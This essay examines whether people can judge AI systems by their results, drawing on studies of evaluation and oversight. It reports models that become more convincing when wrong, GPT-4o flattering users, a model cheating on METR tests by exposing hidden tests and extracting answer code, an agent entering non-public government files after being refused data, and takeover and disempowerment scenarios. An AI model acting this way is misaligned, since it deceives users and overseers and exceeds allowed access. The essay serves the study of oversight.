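The raters worked at least as hard as before. The students spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training and tried slightly more tests. But the wrong programs were now harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote. On the reading questions, the model had always invented some evidence, but after training the invented evidence was more persuasive and the model's arguments no longer contradicted themselves.

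When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness instead, the answers became more accurate and the remaining mistakes misled people much less. This suggests that the ratings caused the trouble, not training itself. The models are now old and small, and people with more time might have caught more mistakes. The experiment is still direct evidence that a judge can become less reliable when someone uses his verdicts as a target.

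### An update that users liked

A similar problem occurred outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

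OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. The company had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, the model did well on automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

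The case resembles Plato's example of a cook who beats a doctor before a jury of children. But OpenAI also relied on early use, including user feedback, to discover the mistake. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked one answer when he read it. People who saw many answers, or heard what the model had told others, had better evidence that it was flattering users.

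This account comes from OpenAI, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Complaints may be more informative than praise, as with patients who report that nobody explained their pills.

### Rating the advice after following it

People who rate a chatbot's advice as soon as they read it are like diners who rate a meal before eating it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried asking for the rating later, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

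The main example is a chatbot that advises shoppers. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which of three televisions have it. If he rates the conversation before he buys, the chatbot can earn a high score by telling him that a television has 8K when it doesn't, because his rating depends on his expectations, which the chatbot influences.

In the new method, another language model simulates what the customer does next and what happens to him. The rater sees this outcome before rating the chatbot. The simulation may be inaccurate, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating.

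Liang and colleagues measured how well the customer really did. He scores 0 if he buys nothing and −1 if the item lacks what he needs. Otherwise, his score is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price he paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs 800 and he pays 1,000, his score is 0.8.

A simulated judge supplied the ratings used to train the chatbot. When it rated conversations immediately, its satisfaction ratings rose during training while customers' true scores fell below zero. When it was shown the outcomes before rating, both rose. True scores followed the same pattern when the chatbot recommended restaurants or university courses.

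The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with the help of the two chatbots. At first, people rated them almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on first impressions and 3.69 to the one trained on simulated outcomes. After buyers learned whether their purchase met their needs, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The average true score was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item, was 64 per cent for the first and 23 per cent for the second.

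This supports Aristotle's choice of a guest who has already dined as the judge. The shoppers couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one at the till, but they could once they knew what they had bought. The shop was an easy case, though, because each purchase either met a stated requirement or didn't, and the researchers had a table with the right answers. To have pension advice rated this way, they would have to simulate forty years, and the rater would need a reason to trust the simulation.

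### Developers who felt faster

Hindsight doesn't help a user who misjudges what has already happened to him. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear example among programmers, from a trial run at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, established software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, each taking about two hours, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked.

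Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the study's participants could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 per cent, and after the study they still thought it had reduced it by 20 per cent. Experts in economics had predicted a reduction of 39 per cent, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38 per cent.

These developers were expert users who knew their projects well, and they could presumably tell whether the finished code was good. But to judge whether AI saved time, they had to estimate how long the same task would have taken without it, and using a tool doesn't show anyone that. Working with AI may also have felt faster because it was less tiring, though the trial doesn't establish this.

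The slowdown was measured in a small group of developers using early-2025 AI tools, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust conclusion than that AI slows developers down.

A larger trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Its raw results, which METR (2026) published in February, show AI reducing working time by 18 per cent for developers from the original study and by 4 per cent for new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR also considers the figures unreliable because some developers refused to take part, not wanting to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

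The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that users expected to benefit most, so METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Developers who say AI saves them time are more likely to be right than they were in early 2025. But their confidence in the tools has made the saving harder to measure, since few of them will work without the tools for long enough to compare.

Users also get more from AI than saved time. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked, because AI can change which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data that she would never have spent days making by hand. She can judge whether the display is useful even if she doesn't know how much time AI saved her.

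### Checking the work of agents

Newer coding tools are often agents, which carry out a whole task by themselves, including editing files and running programs. The user mostly sees the finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people check that work.

The study began with interviews of 12 regular users of AI. Several said they kept up a conversation with an agent without thinking about what it was doing, and looked only at whether the result worked. Some did this knowingly to save effort on unimportant tasks. Others realized they were doing it only when something went wrong, as when one person's chatbot cited an article that didn't exist.

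The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it contained an error that an automatic check caught, and in the remaining two it contained a silent error, which the check didn't catch. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that passing the check didn't prove the code was right.

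People fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, users did more than run the automatic check, but often what they did couldn't have revealed the error. In one task, the agent's program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again showed nothing wrong. To find the error, a user had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and then notice that the balance wasn't zero. In five cases, users produced evidence like this but didn't see what it meant.

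More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who seldom did, which counts against the view that using a thing is enough to make someone a judge of it.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant said he would have checked more if they had mattered.

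Asking AI to help with the checking may not solve the problem. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 programmers AI-written statements about what a piece of code does. The programmers accurately judged 74 per cent of the correct statements but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence. Explanations in ordinary language didn't help overall. At those rates, someone who saw 50 correct and 50 incorrect statements would accept 37 of the correct ones and about 25 of the incorrect ones, so about two in five accepted statements would be wrong.

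### Which answers are like dinners

The programs in these studies are partly experience goods and partly credence goods. A user learns whether a program handles ordinary cases by running it, but may use it for years before a less common case, such as a refund request, comes up. Other tasks people give to AI also vary in how well users can judge the results from experience.

| Task | Kind of good | What would help the user judge |
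|---|---|---|
| Making a letter friendlier | Experience good | Reading it |
| Recommending a restaurant | Experience good, after the meal | Giving the rating later |
| Writing a program | Experience good for common cases, credence good for rare ones | Tests designed for the rare cases |
| Summarising a long report | Credence good for anyone who won't read the report | Checking some of its claims against the original |
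| Saving working time | Credence good | A trial with and without AI |
| Giving medical advice | Mostly a credence good | A doctor's opinion, or results from many patients |

When people can't judge the result, they seem to judge how the work was done. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine they were patients and watch a technician scan a leg for blood clots. The technician got a satisfactory scan in every version, but people still thought less of a technician who had made an error along the way, even when AI had caught it. They also thought the technician more expert when AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician asked AI for help or worked without it. People who couldn't assess the scan used the evidence they had, but some of it was a poor guide to the technician's skill.

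In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue, as Aristotle's critic would have, that some work needs expert judges. They think ordinary raters are good enough for simple jobs such as labelling pictures, but can't reliably tell whether medical advice or an analysis of a foreign crisis is sound. They propose interviewing experts about how they judge, writing down the standards, and building automated judges that apply them. When they tried this on the neutrality of AI answers about the news, their judge scored 0.86 out of 1 for agreement with the experts' consensus.

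Their employer, Forum AI, builds such judges, so it benefits if people accept the argument. The score also measures agreement with experts, which is a good standard only if the experts are right. It is easier to check whether experts are right about medical advice, because we can see whether patients recover, than about neutrality.

### Results that a machine can check

For some tasks, a user can judge the result as well as an expert can. If a program sorts a list of names, a user can check that the names are in order without knowing how the program works or who wrote it.

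Mathematical proofs are a more surprising case, because geometry was one of the examples that Aristotle's critic used. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and use a program called a proof checker to test whether each line follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. If the checker accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote it, or how many wrong turns they took.

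Formally checked proofs are the best case for judging AI by its outputs. Wen and colleagues' raters could be misled because a wrong argument can sound right, but how an argument sounds has no effect on a proof checker. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means, since a correct proof of the wrong theorem is useless. Confirming this requires some mathematics, though much less than finding the proof.

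Ordinary software tests offer weaker protection than a proof because they cover only the cases that someone thought to try, rather than every case that a theorem describes. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, one program passed every test its rater wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. An earlier program passed 58 per cent of the full set but failed the rater's first test. If developers train or judge a model on passing tests, it can also pass them without doing the task.

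### One model, three scores

METR ran into this difficulty in June 2026, when it measured the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and calculates a "time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines as how long a human takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can work without stopping.

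METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model submitted partial work containing code to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

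How METR treats these attempts makes an enormous difference to the score.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

A model's success rate depends on how the examiner counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If the examiner leaves out those four tasks, the rate is three out of six, or 50 per cent. The range is wider for GPT-5.6 Sol partly because the suite has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only 5 of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and excluding the cheating attempts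 removed all the data for several informative ones.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in other tests and the general trend, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

No one can tell from the output alone which figure is right, because an honest solution and a stolen answer may both pass the test. METR had to look at what the model did, and OpenAI gave METR access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before and during its work. Even a task with an automatic check may therefore need some process-based oversight.

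Written reasoning is useful evidence only if training hasn't made it misleading. If developers punished a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating, it might learn to cheat without mentioning it, much as Prat's generals take the coast road when citizens are watching. For this reason, METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought.

METR was also somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could then come from either a model that doesn't cheat or one that hides its cheating well, and METR says that telling them apart requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

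OpenAI controls that access. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its report before publication. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but it also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

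## AI systems that hold authority

A programmer who distrusts code written by an AI system can refuse to use it, but if an organisation lets the system act on its own decisions, nobody may get the chance to refuse. A government AI system that turned down benefit claims, moved money between accounts or sent inspectors to factories would be more like Aristotle's magistrate than his cook. The people it affects could judge it by results only under the same five conditions that applied to judging the corn commissioners: a shared standard, a result they can perceive, a link from the result to whoever caused it, a way to act on their verdict, and time to act.

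### From checking answers to supervising actions

New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched to help business owners with local rules, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. An employer could still check this advice before taking anyone's money, but an AI agent with access to the payroll could have taken the tips itself.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) explains why findings about systems such as chatbots don't carry over to agents. When a person can review every output, researchers can ask how often the reviewer catches the bad ones. An agent takes a series of actions that nobody approves one at a time, and each may change the situation for the next. Its overseer has to watch the work as it happens and be able to stop it.

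Reviewing every step is seldom practical. An official who handles 50 cases a day can read 50 recommendations. But if an agent takes 40 steps in each case, the official has 2,000 steps to check, which would take nearly 17 hours at 30 seconds each. If he reads only the final decisions, he won't notice when an agent reaches the right decision by opening files it had no right to see.

So far, there is little research on AI systems that hold authority in government. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 much-cited papers on AI in public administration from 2019 to 2025, and none of them was about AI agents. Choosing papers by citations favours older work, so they may have missed some newer studies.

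Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from six agencies. Compliance teams at these agencies typically examined a digital project when it began or changed, but generally didn't monitor it after approving it. Schmitz and colleagues think the departments that use agents will have to do much of the continuous supervision themselves, but the officials described colleagues with heavy workloads and few digital skills. Six interviews in one country can't show how common these problems are.

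Athens questioned its officials before they took office, checked their accounts every prytany (a tenth of the year) and audited them when their terms ended. A ministry that approves an AI agent once and never reviews it again uses only the first of these checks.

According to *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a manager who uses AI agents may be approving a policy for a whole class of actions. Before the agents start, he may therefore need to limit what they can do and make sure others can undo it. This claim is theoretical and does not come from a test. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that an overseer needs enough understanding to see when to step in and enough control to do it. Without control, he creates only an illusion of safety, because he is responsible for harm he can't prevent.

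### When every measure looks good

People who hand a decision to an AI system usually have to give it a goal, and the easiest goals to give are ones they can measure. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argues that this could lead to a slow catastrophe. Trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but badly for helping Bob decide whether Alice would make the country better, because nobody can quickly check the answer. AI systems can try far more strategies than people can, so Christiano expects them to widen the gap between how well the two kinds of goal are achieved.

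He gives the example of law enforcement that aims to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first it might do this by preventing crime. Later it might find that hiding its failures and discouraging complaints works better. People would notice some of these tricks and improve the measures. But as the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to make these improvements too, and would judge that AI by another simple measure. Eventually the systems pursuing the old targets would resist large attempts at reform.

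The English hospitals that met their targets by delaying patients the targets didn't cover had the same problem on a small scale. But a patient who couldn't book an appointment knew it, and could complain to the prime minister. In Christiano's scenario, the systems also shape what citizens notice and believe, so citizens can no longer check the figures against their own experience. Many people really would get richer for a while, and people might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

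Donald Hobson replied in a comment on the essay that systems that learn by trial and error have to make their early errors in public. A system that controls traffic lights might keep cars driving in circles so that they don't count as part of a jam. Drivers would complain, and engineers would fix it. A system told to reduce crime might make the forms for reporting crime longer, and people would soon notice that too. A system would have to stay in use through many such corrections before it found a trick that nobody noticed.

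This is a good reply for systems of limited ability, and Christiano accepts that corrections will work for a time. The disagreement is over whether people can keep up. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely dangers arise in a world where very few humans understand the most important fields. Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which training a model on human approval made raters worse at spotting its mistakes, gives his view limited support. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the scenario is likely enough to worry about, because it requires AI to favour measurable goals much more strongly than human institutions already do. It doesn't claim that its objections are decisive.

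Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that the slow decline could last. He argued that people would use AI systems to undo the manipulation if the systems did roughly what people wanted, and that if people had already lost the power to undo it, they would soon lose control of nearly everything. Christiano agreed that the period might be brief, and said he thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

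The essay also describes a danger that would remain even if people measured results well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would have a reason to do well on every test, since people give more authority to systems that do well. Its record would look like that of a system that simply did its job. Christiano adds that if people are good at correcting small failures, they may see no medium-sized failures to warn them before a large one.

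### An agent on a government portal

A result can be easier to trace to an AI agent than to a magistrate, because a computer can record everything the agent does, though the records help only if somebody reads them in time. It is harder to say who should answer for the result. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that the company that built the model, the company that runs the platform and the agency that uses it each have only partial control.

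In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching public medical spending in Australia accessed non-public files on a government statistics portal. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), it did so after being refused some of the data. OpenAI noticed the breach on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done in training, and told the government on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had not detected it. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

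Someone who read only the agent's findings about medical spending might have seen nothing wrong. The misconduct was in the steps the agent took, and for about eight weeks nobody who could see those steps noticed it. The Australians then waited another month because, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, companies could decide whether to disclose such incidents.

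OpenAI later told a parliamentary committee that it now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this let it notify the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. If so, much of the delay was avoidable.

Australians knew what had happened and which company was responsible, but they had no obvious way to punish it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including a regulator and a deadline for reporting incidents. Companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties, which gives them less reason to hide incidents. The government is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system, which would establish in advance who is responsible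 for an agent's actions.

### Losing the power to act on a verdict

A new law helps citizens only while they have power over the people who enforce it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose this power little by little, without any AI system trying to take it.

People influence economies and states deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but also because economies and states need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, although people overlook it because they have never lived without it. Aristotle similarly warned that a city that shuts out the poor fills itself with enemies. Athens also needed its poorer citizens to row its warships. But a ruler who doesn't need the poor and can't be hurt by them can ignore both considerations.

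A government that gets 80% of its revenue by taxing people's work and spending loses 40% of its revenue if angry citizens withhold half of what they owe. If taxes on AI companies' profits come to supply 90% and citizens only 10%, the same protest costs it 5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. They make a similar argument about force. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse an order, whereas automated forces might not refuse and could detect a protest before it grew.

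They expect competition to push people in this direction, because companies and countries that keep humans in charge may lose to those that don't. Some remedies could make matters worse. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people will depend on the state more than it depends on them. Elections might continue while crime and corruption fell and public services improved. A citizen who judged the government by these results would approve of it while losing the ability to dismiss it.

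One reply is that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens' work, taxes and military service, so it is only a partial test.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. But people who were losing their incomes might interrupt that progress by striking, voting for bans or boycotting the AI companies' products. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that each step benefits somebody, and that strikes and boycotts will no longer work if people wait too long.

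Australia's response to a fairly minor incident suggests that governments can still notice a problem and act. It also shows the pressure to continue using AI. Defence minister Richard Marles said Australia couldn't run away from the technology if it wanted to keep as much control over its future as possible.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes ways people could lose power but doesn't measure how likely this is. The argument depends on AI replacing most human work, but Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share of American national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. They propose tracking such figures, along with the share of major company decisions that AI makes, so that people can see the change before it is complete. Christiano said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that once AI systems do almost everything, people won't be able to reverse the change,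 because the AI systems doing nearly all the work won't want them to.

### Which decisions to delegate

A ministry could reasonably let an agent sort its incoming letters and judge it only by results. Suppose the agent sorts 10,000 letters in a month, and an auditor checks 400 of them at random and finds that 12 went to the wrong department. The error rate is probably between 1.3 and 4.7 per cent. If clerks used to misdirect 6 per cent, the ministry has good evidence after one month that the agent does better, without needing to know how it works. Schmitz and colleagues note that much public work is repetitive and well documented, so there may be many tasks like this.

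Results are a much poorer test of an agent that makes a few important decisions a year, each with a small chance of causing a disaster. Like the ruler who dismissed most of his night watchmen, it could be careless for years without causing a disaster. People would have to examine its methods and limit its powers before it acted.

| Decision | How often it comes up | If it goes wrong | Who can measure the result |
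|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a letter to a department | Thousands of times a month | Someone forwards the letter | The department that receives it |
| Timing traffic lights | Constantly | Engineers restore the old timings | Drivers and road sensors |
| Refusing a sickness benefit | Often | Back pay may come too late | Claimants, if they can appeal |
| Ordering armed force | Rarely | Nobody can bring back the dead | Often only the forces involved |

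An agency can sometimes divide a decision between an AI agent and an official. It might let the agent approve benefit claims but send every proposed refusal to the official, because a mistaken refusal may leave a sick person without food, which is worse than the state losing some money on a mistaken payment.

Many small decisions can also have a large combined effect. A single agent may handle every claim in the country, so one error in its instructions could make it wrongly refuse 100,000 people overnight and overwhelm the officials who hear appeals. The agency should therefore limit how many decisions the agent can make before someone checks a sample.

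A decision is also reversible only while somebody else can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations to stop training people for tasks that they think AI will take over. If the ministry dismisses its clerks and nobody learns their job, it may have to keep the agent even after a bad audit. Keeping some clerks practised in the work costs money, and it will look like waste in years when the agent does well.

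Officials can be slow, biased or corrupt, so refusing to delegate to an AI agent that makes fewer mistakes will harm some people. The case for refusing anyway is strongest where the decision affects people's ability to judge the agent. An agent shouldn't choose which of its own cases the auditors see, count the complaints against itself, or command the police who would have to enforce a court's order to shut it down. The Athenian assembly made a similar mistake when it voted Peisistratus the bodyguard he then used to seize power.
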